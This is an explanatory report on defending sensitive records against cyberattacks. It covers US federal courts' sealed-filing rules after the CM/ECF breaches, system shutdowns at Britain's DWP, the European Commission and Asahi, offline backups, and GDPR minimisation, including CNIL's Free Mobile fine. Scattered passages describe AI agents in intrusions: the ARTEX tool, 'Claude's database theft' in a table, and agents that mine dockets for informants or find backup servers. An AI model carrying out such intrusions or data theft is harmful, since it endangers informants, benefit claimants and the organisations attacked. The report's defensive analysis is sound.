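In December 2020, US officials warned that hackers were exploiting software from SolarWinds. The federal judiciary stopped using the company's network monitoring tool and began investigating an apparent breach of its electronic filing system, CM/ECF. On January 6, 2021, it announced new rules for "highly sensitive documents", according to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021). Lawyers would submit them on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and courts would keep them on a stand-alone computer. The judiciary acknowledged the administrative burden but considered confidentiality more important.

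Each court decided for itself which documents qualified. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Courts Adopt Different Views of ‘Highly Sensitive’ Post Hack* (2021) reviewed orders from 17 courts and found early agreement on documents about national intelligence and criminal surveillance, but less agreement on other documents. The Eastern District of Virginia, which handles many national security cases, required paper for every sealed document. It issued a similar order in July 2025, so it had evidently relaxed the rule in the meantime.

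National guidance soon narrowed the category. In *Additional Information Regarding Highly Sensitive Documents*, a memo from the judiciary's Administrative Office, Edwards (2021) withdrew earlier advice to treat all search warrants as highly sensitive, explaining that most warrants don't contain the kind of information that state hackers want.

The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Highly Sensitive Documents Definition & Guidance* contains the standard definition, which covers a "narrow subset" of sealed documents that a skilled hacker is more likely to look for, or whose exposure would do unusual harm. Examples include secret filings about national security investigations, and source code whose disclosure could have international repercussions. The definition excludes most applications for search warrants and wiretaps, and most filings about defendants who cooperate with prosecutors. A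 party must request the special treatment, and the judge weighs the possible harm against the extra work.

Courts must keep these documents in a secure paper filing system or on an encrypted drive attached to an air-gapped computer. Under the guidance, courts are to move a document back into CM/ECF, still sealed if necessary, as soon as the situation allows.

### The breach reported in August 2025

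On August 7, 2025, the judiciary disclosed "escalated cyberattacks" on its case management system, CM/ECF (U.S. Courts, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System*, 2025). It didn't name the attackers or list what they took. Most of what is known comes from journalists' anonymous sources and from a report that Bloomberg reporters saw part of.

According to Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025), the hackers had access for several years. They used stolen logins and a flaw in an outdated server, and searched specifically for sealed records. Investigators found evidence that the hackers belonged to a Russian state-sponsored group. Neither the judiciary nor these reports mention any use of AI.

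A source told Bloomberg Law that the weaknesses resembled those in the 2020 breach (*Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach*, 2025). In the fall of 2024, the courts hired a security company to deal with the newer breach, but they announced only in May 2025 that they would require a second proof of identity at login. At least seven months passed between the hiring and the first of the summer's paper-only orders, and most courts kept putting ordinary sealed documents into the system during that time.

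### What was still online

Nobody has disclosed whether the hackers obtained any document that a court was keeping offline. If the court followed the rule, the document wasn't in CM/ECF for them to open, but there is no public list of the stolen documents to confirm this. Senator Ron Wyden asked for an independent, public review of both breaches, and the Administrative Office sidestepped the request, according to Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025).

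*Russia is suspected to be behind breach of federal court filing system* (The New York Times, 2025) comes closest to an assessment. After the first breach, investigators hand-delivered search warrants that might identify sources, and prosecutors in some districts filed sensitive charges on paper. Former Justice Department officials called this an improvement but said it "did not entirely mitigate the risk", given the size of the system and the complexity of the cases. Their opinion about the risk doesn't establish which documents the hackers took.

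Much sealed material was still online. The hackers targeted sealed documents in cases involving espionage, fraud, money laundering and agents of foreign governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025). Some of the cases had already closed. In the summer of 2025, four and a half years after the original rule, administrators were still telling courts to remove their most sensitive documents from the system quickly.

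The rules explain much of this. The standard definition left most sealed documents in CM/ECF, and even a qualifying document stayed there unless someone requested different treatment. Courts may never have moved documents filed before 2021, and they may have returned some offline documents to CM/ECF. An espionage case also produces many routine sealed filings, which may not have seemed sensitive enough to justify the extra work.

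The definition depends on guessing what a spy will want to read. Some of the 2025 searches covered midlevel criminal cases around New York City and elsewhere, including cases against people with Russian and Eastern European surnames. A sealed filing in an ordinary fraud case can show a foreign government who is talking to American prosecutors. The 2021 advice on search warrants may well have been right about most of them, but a hacker who copied them all could use an AI model to pick out the few that mention an informant.

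### A summer of paper-only filing

Several courts responded by requiring paper for much more than highly sensitive documents. On July 24, 2025, the Southern District of Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents as hard copies. Five days later, the Eastern District of Virginia extended paper-only filing to all sealed documents. That court's *Procedures for the Filing of Sealed Documents* (2025) calls this "the best way" to secure the system while preserving public access to everything else.

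The Western District of Virginia issued an identical order on August 11, according to Woods Rogers' *In Wake of Cyber Threats, Federal Courts Change Process* (2025). Maryland required paper for sealed criminal filings, and the Eastern District of Washington required it for everything sealed or meant only for a judge. The court in Brooklyn instead set up an online submission process outside CM/ECF, as Polantz and Graef report in *Federal courts go old school to paper filings after hack*. By Bloomberg Law's count, at least 14 of the 94 federal district courts had changed their procedures by mid-August.

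Paper-only filing didn't last, and Maryland's rule ended after 44 days. In late September the Administrative Office introduced Sealed Document Security, which lets lawyers file sealed documents through CM/ECF again but prevents anyone from viewing them there afterward. More than 20 courts issued orders adopting it within about two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025).

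| Period | Ordinary sealed documents | Highly sensitive documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before January 2021 | Mostly in CM/ECF | Mostly in CM/ECF |
| January 2021 to July 2025 | In CM/ECF in most courts | On paper or an offline computer |
| July to September 2025 | On paper only in some courts | On paper or an offline computer |
| Since late September 2025 | Filed in CM/ECF, but not viewable there | On paper or an offline computer |

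Under the new arrangement, users can submit documents but can't retrieve them. That should stop a thief with a lawyer's stolen login, one of the two routes the hackers used. It's less clear whether it protects against the other route, the flawed server. The order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Procedures for the Filing of Sealed Documents* (2025) doesn't explain where the files go after filing. If they stay on a connected machine, a hacker who takes control of it might still be able to read them.

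### The position in 2026

Bankruptcy courts adopted the same approach in the spring of 2026. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nebraska's *General Order 26-04 Procedures for Access and Management of Sealed Documents* (2026) covers existing sealed documents as well as new ones, so older sealed files there are no longer viewable online. In a notice published in May, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) excluded documents that are restricted but not sealed, such as statements of people's social security numbers, which would interest identity thieves, though perhaps not spies.

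Highly sensitive documents remain under stricter rules, and courts still define them differently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee (2025) limits the category to information likely to interest a hostile foreign government's intelligence service. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Regarding the Filing, Service, and Management of Highly Sensitive Documents* (2025) includes anything that would put a person at extreme risk. A witness against a local drug gang could therefore qualify for offline protection in the Wisconsin court but probably not in the Tennessee one.

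The judiciary treats these measures as a stopgap until it replaces CM/ECF. It has sped up the replacement by two to three years because of the 2025 attacks, and six district courts were due to start testing parts of the new system in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026). To help pay for it, the price of viewing court records will rise from 10 to 12 cents a page on January 1, 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026). In June, Wyden and Senator John Kennedy introduced a bill that would impose cybersecurity standards and reviews on the new system. Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for more open courts, supports the bill.

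### What paper costs

The courts seem to have published no figures on travel, courier bills or delayed hearings, so the size of these burdens is unknown. If a court received 3,000 sealed filings a year and each took 90 minutes to deliver, the deliveries would take 4,500 hours, about two and a half full-time jobs. If only one filing in 50 had to be on paper, they would take 90 hours. This difference is the practical argument for a narrow definition, and probably one reason the broad rules ended so quickly.

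Maryland let lawyers mail their sealed filings, which avoids the trip to the courthouse but can add days. That delay matters a great deal for a warrant that an agent needs the same afternoon, though it may not matter for a trade secret in a slow lawsuit. Lawyers far from the courthouse, and judges working away from it, can also no longer open the file themselves.

Blocking online viewing has some of the same drawbacks, because the system no longer delivers sealed documents to the other side and lawyers have to do so by other means. *More Rules and Hurdles* (2025), a National Law Journal article reprinted by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that business litigator Monte Mann expects disputes in which one side accuses the other of late delivery. Lawyers can use email if both sides agree, but a document that nobody can view in the court's system may then be in several law firms' mailboxes,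 which could be easier to break into.

The public also loses access. PACER showed a one-page notice in place of sealed documents and still charged the usual fee for it. A Court Watch reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for documents that judges had since unsealed. Half of the clerks replaced the notice with the document, and the other half didn't reply. Court Watch also found no uniform procedure in the new orders for reviewing whether sealed papers should stay secret.

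Prompt unsealing would help security as well as openness. Courts can't delete case records as a company might delete old customer files, but a document that the public can read is no longer worth stealing. Edwards' memo reminded courts that judiciary policy encourages them to set a date for unsealing or to review sealed records regularly. Either practice would leave fewer secrets in the system, though courts could never safely publish some, such as an informant's name.

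Paper also needs physical protection. Florida's court asked lawyers to deliver filings in a plain envelope marked "SEALED DOCUMENT", which would help a thief identify them. Adam Hickey, a partner at Mayer Brown, recommends handing documents over in person to someone who shows identification and proves a connection to the case. A burglar or a bribed clerk could still steal paper filings, but only from one courthouse at a time, whereas the 2025 hackers apparently targeted at least eight district courts remotely.

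A fire or flood can destroy the only copy of a paper file. The lawyers who filed a document will usually have their own copy, but a judge's sealed order may exist only at the court until somebody sends it out. Keeping a second copy in another building solves this problem, but the court then has another room to guard. Staff also can't search paper by name, so a judge may not notice that the same informant appears in two sealed cases.

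### Copies and clues outside the safe

Nearly every paper filing starts on a connected computer. A prosecutor drafts it, colleagues comment by email, and an office printer may keep a copy. The standard guidance warns judges and their staff not to discuss the contents of highly sensitive documents over any network, but has no similar rule for lawyers' drafts.

The SolarWinds hackers may have reached about 3% of the Justice Department's email accounts, according to G5 Cyber Security's *US Judiciary adds safeguards after potential breach in SolarWinds hack*, a short summary of another outlet's report. If a draft passes through six mailboxes, each with an independent 3% chance of exposure, it has about a 17% chance of being exposed. Hackers choose their targets, so the risk would be higher for a prosecutor who handles spy cases and lower for most others. Writing the document on an offline laptop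 and printing it over a cable would keep the draft out of email, and is realistic for a few filings a year.

The docket, the public list of filings in a case, can also reveal secrets. Under the guidance, courts should use neutral entries that reveal nothing about a highly sensitive document, but an entry still shows that something happened on a particular date. Prosecutors can ask a judge to shorten a prisoner's sentence in return for help with another case, and the Eastern District of Virginia lets them file these requests under seal. If a sealed entry appears two years after sentencing and the prisoner is then released early, other prisoners may guess why. An AI agent could look for that pattern across thousands of public dockets without breaking into any system. A court could hide the pattern by adding a sealed entry at the same point in every case, whether or not the defendant cooperated.

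## Shutting systems down during an attack: Britain's benefits department, the European Commission and Asahi

The US courts chose in advance which documents to keep off the network, but an organization that discovers an intruder has to decide quickly what to disconnect, and may have to switch off services that people depend on. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the European Commission both switched off such services in the autumn of 2026. A year earlier, at the Japanese brewer Asahi, the attack itself disabled the systems, and the company had to sell beer without them.

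### Six days without Universal Credit online

The DWP pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British government department. It detected the attack on the night of Thursday, November 26, 2026, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, puts the first suspicious activity on Wednesday evening and the shutdown on Thursday. Most reports give the later date, which would mean the department probably reacted within hours, but on Faisal's timeline the intruders may have had most of a day before the shutdown.

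The Department for Work and Pensions announced the shutdown on Friday morning in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), which described it as a precaution. Сизов reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham later told members of parliament that the department had followed a well-rehearsed plan.

The shutdown affected online services for nine benefits and pensions, according to Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*. They included Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people with extra costs. The shutdown also affected Tell Us Once, which families use to report a death to the government. None of the roughly 8.4 million people who claim Universal Credit could open the online journal where they report changes to their earnings or circumstances, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms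 cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

Payments, about 2.5 million a day, continued, so the department could apparently take its websites offline without stopping the system that sends the money. The first day, a Friday, is weak evidence for this, because DWP insiders told The Guardian that Friday's payments would already have gone out earlier in the week, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a summary of other outlets' coverage. But payments were still going out the following Tuesday. Some claimants reported missed or delayed payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), which gives no number or cause. Even if only one payment in 10,000 failed, 250 people a day would go without money.

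On Monday the department put 600 extra staff on its phone lines. If each answered 40 calls a day, together they could take 24,000 a day. At that rate they would need 350 working days to speak to every Universal Credit claimant once, so phones can replace a website for urgent cases but not for everybody.

Universal Credit came back online on December 2, six days after the attack, while pensions and PIP stayed offline. A day later, access to Universal Credit could still be intermittent, and the department had not restored everything, according to *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026). The department has promised that nobody will lose money because of things they couldn't do during the outage. But Citizens Advice, a charity, says people can ask to backdate most claims, but not claims for PIP and two other disability benefits, which they can still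 make by phone. Someone who spent four days trying to get through to claim one of these three benefits might therefore lose four days of payments unless the department makes an exception. The charity advises people to write down when they called and how long they waited.

Several outlets reported that criminals also exploited the outage by posing as the DWP and asking claimants for their bank details. Claimants who can't log in to check whether a message is real are easier to fool, so a shutdown that protects the department's database can expose some of the people in it to this kind of theft.

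The department told a member of parliament on December 3 that it had not estimated the cost of the incident, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

*Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the DWP has found "no evidence of customer data loss", although some of the affected systems held personal data. This is encouraging but not very informative so soon after an attack. Latitude's first count of victims was far too low, and missing logs limited the PowerSchool investigation. The DWP hasn't described its logs. Deleting more records beforehand would have been difficult, since the department pays some people for decades and needs their details throughout.

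### What officials said about AI

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Later in the same answer he said more firmly that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office was more cautious that day, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. Work and Pensions Secretary Pat McFadden told the House of Commons that "we believe" AI tools enabled it.

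None of them explained what the AI did. It may have helped people write programs, or an AI agent may have carried out the intrusion. The government hasn't named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment.

Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because an ordinary script like the PowerSchool thief's is fast too. Investigators may have better evidence that they can't publish, such as an AI agent's notes or traces of a known tool. Burnham also used the hearing to argue for an international agreement on AI safety (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*), so he had a reason to emphasize AI's role.

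The claim fits the reported rise in AI-assisted attacks. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had recorded more of them in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise could come from investigators getting better at recognizing AI tools.

Burnham has ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of every department's defenses. In January the government had admitted that its approach to its own security had failed and that it would miss its target of protecting all government organizations from known weaknesses by 2030.

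### Ten days of disruption at the European Commission

The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on October 22, 2026, and confirmed it on October 26 after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Commission took several applications offline. The incident reportedly disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

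The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX, the free agent program used in other attacks that autumn. This is more specific than anything the British government has published, but it comes from a news report, not the Commission.

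Regnier said only that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach "affecting Commission staff as a whole". That could be true even if, for example, the attackers had stolen 500 employees' medical claims. The Commission also said it had notified "affected individuals", so it evidently believed the attack had affected some people, though it didn't explain how.

The public learned of the attack on November 19, four weeks after the first signs, after Politico reported it. Regnier said that publicizing defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a fair reason for silence while defenders are removing an intruder, but the DWP announced its shutdown by the next morning and revealed little. It had little choice, since millions of people would have noticed. An organization that disconnects only internal systems can keep an attack secret for longer, but unless it privately warns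 any employees whose data the thieves took, they have less time to protect themselves.

By November 19 the Commission had restored most of the applications and contained many parts of the attack. Regnier declined to say whether the attack was over, and the investigation was still open. This was the third incident the Commission had disclosed in 2026, though officials have not linked the three.

### Handwritten orders at Asahi

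Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. On September 29, 2025, a ransomware attack crippled Asahi's ordering and distribution systems and temporarily halted production, according to Newsweek's *Is beer the answer to AI cyberattacks?* (2026). The article gives no sign that the attackers used AI.

Asahi employees visited customers to take orders by hand. One drinks wholesaler faxed handwritten orders to Asahi, which faxed back when its trucks were ready to leave the factory. Staff kept track with spreadsheets. Kenji Hamada, the president of Asahi Group Japan, said the company had gone back to the Showa era, which ended in 1989.

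Asahi resumed beer shipments, but at a slower pace. The owner of a liquor shop in Osaka told reporters his sales had fallen by around 20%. Asahi restored electronic ordering in December, at least nine weeks after the attack, and its logistics returned to normal in February 2026, after at least four months.

Paper worked as a fallback for Asahi partly because a beer order is short. It lists a customer, a product, a quantity and a date, and a mistake leads to a wrong delivery. A benefits decision depends on a person's history, so an official with only a notepad can record a change of address but can't easily work out what somebody is owed. Both kinds of organization also need copies of phone numbers, price lists and forms that they can read while the network is down.

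Fax machines can let intruders in. Many modern printers with a fax function are connected to the office network, and internet fax services carry many of the same risks as email. In 2018 the security company Check Point showed how hackers could exploit flaws in certain HP printers to take control of them and possibly reach the rest of the network. A company that keeps a fax for emergencies would do better to connect it only to a phone line.

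Faxing also doesn't seem to be unique to Japan. Newsweek cites surveys in which 37.9% of respondents in Japan used fax at work in the 2025 financial year, compared with 69% in the United States in a 2023 survey. The comparison is approximate because the years differ, but it is hard to argue from these figures that Japan has been unusually well prepared.

Handwritten orders kept some of Asahi's sales going. They did nothing for any personal data that the attackers had copied before the systems failed.

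### What a shutdown can still save

Disconnecting a system stops any copying still under way through that connection. It also cuts off the intruders' commands, so they can't move to other machines, and gives defenders time to replace passwords. If the intruders planned to lock the files, disconnecting quickly may prevent an outage like Asahi's.

The three recoveries are consistent with this. The DWP restored its largest online service after six days and the Commission's disruption lasted a little over ten days, while Asahi needed months. The comparison is weak, though, because nobody has disclosed whether the attackers in the first two cases intended to lock anything, so the DWP and the Commission may have faced milder attacks.

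A shutdown can't bring back data that has already been stolen. On December 31, 2024, criminals broke into the online portal of the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people in England and Wales who can't afford one. The agency discovered the intrusion in April 2025 and shut many of its digital services from May, according to Solicitor News' *Legal aid systems restored after cyberattack as ministers push faster reform*. Ministers later confirmed that the criminals had accessed extensive data, including sensitive personal details. The shutdown may have prevented further theft, but the intruders had already had at least three months before the agency discovered them.

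Disconnection also has to cut off the route the attacker is using. A thief with a stolen access token can copy a business's records directly from its cloud provider, as happened to Salesforce customers through Drift, so a business that unplugs its offices would also have to cancel the token. Ransomware that is already running can lock the files on its own machine without a connection, so a late disconnection protects only the machines the ransomware hasn't reached.

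Investigators usually prefer that staff disconnect a computer and leave it switched on. Its working memory may contain the intruder's programs and keys, and turning off the power erases them. But if ransomware is visibly locking files, switching the computer off may save the rest.

### How fast the shutdown has to be

In earlier cases, thieves took from minutes to days to copy data. The table shows how much data a shutdown would have saved at different times after copying began, assuming the thief copied at a steady rate.

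| Case | Time spent copying | Saved by a shutdown after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 1 day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SingHealth, 2018 | 8 days | 99.9% | 99.5% | 88% |
| Claude's database theft, 2025 | About 4 hours | 96% | 75% | Nothing |
| Cloudflare's support cases, 2025 | 3 minutes 22 seconds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The figure for Claude is the midpoint of Anthropic's two-to-six-hour range, which includes time spent sorting the data. The percentages in every row overstate the benefit of shutting down, because a thief who knows what is valuable will copy it first.

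SingHealth's defenders could have waited until the next day to decide on a shutdown and still saved most of the records. Against an agent that finishes in four hours, they would have had to act during the same shift. At Cloudflare, a shutdown triggered by the copying would have come too late. The defenders could have prevented the theft only by noticing the thief during the days of exploration beforehand.

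An organization therefore needs to act before it is certain that it is under attack. The Commission took four days to confirm that it had been attacked. Some ARTEX intrusions gained administrator-level access in three hours, and an attacker working at that pace could do so 32 times in four days. The Commission may have taken its applications offline well before October 26. If so, the wait for confirmation did no harm.

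Attacks also happen at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. That would be most of the team at a South Korean savings bank with six security employees. Small organizations will be able to shut systems down overnight only if the shutdown is automatic.

The usual objection to automatic shutdowns is that false alarms would interrupt real work. If a detector wrongly cut off a service once a month and staff needed an hour each time to check and reconnect it, the service would be down for 12 hours a year. Universal Credit's online service was down for about 144 hours after a single attack, which equals 12 years of such false alarms. Automatic shutdown therefore seems worthwhile if it prevents even one outage that long in 12 years, but this assumes staff can reconnect the service within an hour, when at three in the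 morning they might need six.

Attackers can exploit automatic shutdowns too. Someone who only wants to disrupt a benefits system could imitate a theft to trigger a shutdown. This is a good reason to make the first automatic step small, such as freezing one account, as the FBI recommends, or blocking large exports while ordinary use continues. A person can then decide whether to take the whole service offline.

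Limiting how fast anyone can copy records gives defenders more time to shut a system down. If SingHealth had limited each account to 1,000 patients' records an hour, a thief would have needed about 62 days to take 1.5 million using one account, or about 30 hours using 50. The limit would have inconvenienced very few staff, because treating patients rarely requires that many records, though the hospital would have needed an exception for billing and statistics. It would not have protected the prime minister's records, because a thief could have retrieved one patient's records without reaching the limit.

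### Offline backups

A company hit by ransomware can restore its files if it still has a backup, so intruders look for backups during the discovery stage and try to delete or lock them before they attack the main systems. If the backup server accepts the same administrator password as everything else, one stolen password gives them access to both. An AI agent that lists every machine on the network will probably find the backup server quickly.

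Attackers cannot reach an offline backup while it is disconnected. Staff connect a drive or tape, copy the data onto it, then disconnect it. The backup is vulnerable during the copying, and malware can stay dormant until then, so a careful organization rotates several drives and never connects them all at once. It also tests restoring from them occasionally, because a failed drive in storage looks the same as a working one.

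An organization that restores its data from a copy loses everything that changed since the copy was made. With weekly copies, that is three and a half days of work on average. A department making 2.5 million payments a day would have to reconstruct the records of nearly 9 million payments. Daily copies would cut this to about 1.25 million, but somebody would have to handle the drives every day.

Restoring systems is slow as well. Copying 100 terabytes back over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than nine days, and the restored systems then have to be checked. A company can shorten the outage by deciding beforehand what to restore first. Asahi, for example, would presumably have wanted its order system before its old marketing videos. Holding less data also makes restoration faster, so deletion helps even when no data is stolen.

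A long intrusion can leave an organization without a clean backup. The criminals at the Legal Aid Agency were inside its systems for at least three months before anyone noticed. If an organization keeps backups for only 30 days, all of them may date from after such a break-in and contain whatever the intruder installed. Keeping backups for a year would give it a clean copy, but would also preserve a year's worth of records it had meant to delete.

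An organization can avoid most of that conflict by backing up programs and settings separately from personal data. The programs contain little private information, apart from any passwords left in them, so the organization can keep those backups for a year and set a shorter limit for personal data. When staff restore an old copy, they have to delete again whatever the organization has deleted since the copy was made. To do that, they need a list of deletions that doesn't repeat the deleted details, such as a list of record numbers.

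Backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen files, and good backups may have encouraged criminals to rely more on such threats. Organizations should also encrypt their backups, because anyone who steals an unencrypted drive can read the whole database without hacking anything.

### People who can't wait

The harm from an outage depends on how long the people affected can wait. A shop without beer loses sales, but a family whose benefit payment doesn't arrive may miss the rent, even if the money is promised later. After the DWP attack, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people might consider opening a second bank account to "add a bit of resilience". A second account would help during an outage at a bank but would not replace a missing benefit payment, and the households most at risk from a late payment are the least likely to have savings to put in one.

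Delays in hospitals can themselves harm patients. Singapore's internet cut-off disrupted stroke care even though the hospitals' internal systems kept running. Ransomware can block access to patient records, laboratory results and medicine lists at the same time, without warning.

Hospitals may have more practice than most organizations at working without a live connection. Newsweek cites US government figures showing that 74% of hospitals surveyed in 2025 often or sometimes sent patient records by mail or fax, and 81% received them that way. But exchanging records by fax is different from treating a ward full of patients without being able to look up their allergies, and a hospital can't fax records that are on a locked server.

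A hospital that finds an intruder therefore has a harder decision than the Commission had with its leave requests. If the thief has finished copying, a shutdown can't protect the stolen records and could delay treatment. If the intruder is preparing to lock the systems, waiting could cause a much longer outage. The hospital often won't know which is true. Cutting the internet connection while keeping the internal network running is a reasonable first step, since it interrupts theft and outside control but lets doctors keep using patient records. It would not stop ransomware already inside and set to run at a particular time.

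Before any attack, the hospital can plan an afternoon disconnected from the internet, with extra staff present and the connection ready to restore. It would then find out which treatments depend on an outside link and give those a separate line. Every few hours, it could also print a short list of each inpatient's medicines and allergies, or save the list to a laptop with no network connection, and destroy the previous version. The list would contain sensitive information about perhaps a few hundred people, not the millions in the main database, and a nurse could use it within a minute of the computers going down.

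## What the GDPR requires and what it has changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires organizations to limit the personal data they hold. It applies to organizations in the European Union and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so the law covers staff files and IP addresses as well as customer records.

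### The articles that matter for data theft

| Article | What it requires | Effect on a theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5(1)(c), data minimization | Personal data must be adequate, relevant and no more than the purpose needs | The thief gets fewer details about each person |
| 5(1)(e), storage limitation | An organization may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose needs it | The thief finds fewer old records |
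| 17, erasure | An organization must delete a person's data on request in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data | The thief misses people who asked |
| 25, protection by design and by default | An organization must build these principles into its systems, and use only the necessary data unless someone chooses otherwise | The thief finds fewer fields and narrower access |
| 32, security | An organization must take security measures suited to the risk | The thief has more trouble getting in |

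The GDPR sets no general retention period. An organization has to work out what each piece of data is for and how long that purpose lasts, then be ready to defend its answer to a regulator. A shop might need a customer's phone number only until the parcel arrives, but need the invoice for as long as tax law requires.

The law doesn't require disconnection either. Article 32 mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and pseudonymization, which means replacing names with codes. It leaves the choice of measures to the organization. A regulator could fault a hospital for leaving its patient database exposed to the internet, but the hospital could respond by strengthening its logins instead of disconnecting the database.

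Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, call the GDPR's approach risk-based. Article 25 requires organizations to consider "the state of the art" and "the cost of implementation". This flexibility lets one law cover both a bakery and a bank, though neither can be certain it has done enough. It also allows the standard to rise without new legislation. If AI agents make break-ins more frequent, a login system that was adequate for the risk in 2023 may not be adequate now.

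Minimization can require more data. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out that data must also be "adequate", and that a system may need more information about underrepresented groups to treat them accurately.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 or 17 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Articles 25 and 32 it is half that. Keeping data too long therefore carries a higher maximum fine than protecting it badly, although Article 5 also contains a general security principle that regulators can use. Most fines are far below these limits. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000.

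### Free Mobile's 15 million old contracts

In October 2024 an attacker got into the systems of Free Mobile and Free, two French telecom companies in the Iliad group, and accessed data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including some bank account numbers. More than 2,500 people complained to CNIL, the French privacy regulator, which inspected both companies and fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million, according to CNIL's *Data breach* (2026).

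Both companies had weak login checks for employees' remote connections, and their systems for detecting unusual behavior didn't work. Their emails to customers also left out legally required information, such as how they could protect themselves.

CNIL found excessive retention only at Free Mobile. *CNIL Sanctions Free Mobile And Free For Various Breaches Of The GDPR* (Bossi Malafosse, 2026) reports that the company held data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier, including 3 million that had ended over ten years earlier. Free Mobile hadn't finished introducing its deletion system.

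CNIL accepted that Free Mobile had to keep some of this data for ten years to meet its accounting duties, but objected that the company had never separated that data from everything else it held on former subscribers.

| When the contract ended | Contracts | What accounting duties could justify keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than ten years ago | 3 million | Probably nothing |
| Five to ten years ago | About 12 million | Only the data needed for the accounts |

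Neither CNIL nor Bossi Malafosse reports how many of these old contracts were among the 24 million the attacker reached. If all of them were, a lawful deletion policy would have removed about 12% of the contracts and reduced another 50% to accounting data. An invoice needs a name and an address but rarely a birth date, so the attacker would still have obtained less data about each person in the second group.

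CNIL also considered each company's finances and the number of people affected, so the €12 million difference between the two fines can't be attributed to over-retention alone. Together, the fines come to €1.75 per contract. The Free Mobile fine was the 27th largest of 3,072 recorded under the GDPR, according to Enforcement Tracker's *FREE MOBILE*.

CNIL gave Free Mobile six months to finish sorting and deleting data. In May, Newman (2026) reported in *Iliad appeals French €42m privacy fine over 2024 cyberattack* that Iliad had appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

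CNIL had fined companies before for keeping data too long. In 2019 it fined the property company Sergic €400,000 after a user found that changing a number in a web address opened other people's rental applications. Sergic had kept rejected applicants' documents indefinitely. In November 2022 CNIL fined the messaging platform Discord €800,000, partly because it had no retention policy. Discord held nearly 2.5 million French accounts unused for more than three years.

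No theft prompted the Discord fine, so regulators can act before data leaks. But outsiders can't see how long a company keeps its records, and the inspections at Free Mobile and Sergic began with complaints about leaks that had already exposed the old records.

### Less data in the cloud

Fines show what regulators object to, but the law matters more if it changes what thousands of other companies store. Demirer and colleagues measured this with seven years of records from a large cloud provider, which show how much data each customer stored and how much computing it bought.

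The study compared companies that used only European data centers with companies in the same industry and with similar cloud use that used only American ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without the GDPR. It requires that the two groups followed parallel trends before the law took effect, which they did in the two years before May 2018. The storage comparison covered about 32,700 companies.

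| | First year after the GDPR | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data stored | 12.9% less | 25.7% less |
| Computing used | 7.8% less | 15.4% less |

The estimates are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls when read as percentages. In ordinary percentages, companies used about 23% less storage and 14% less computing in the second year. Manufacturers cut back more than software or service companies. Companies in countries with stricter regulators also seemed to cut back more, but that difference could be due to chance.

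Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that any company deleted data. If American companies' storage grew by 50% in those two years, a gap of 23% would mean that European companies' storage still grew by 16%.

Gigabytes are also a poor measure of what a thief could take. A million customer records of a thousand characters each fit in one gigabyte, so a company could delete old videos and cut its storage by a quarter while keeping the records of every customer it ever had.

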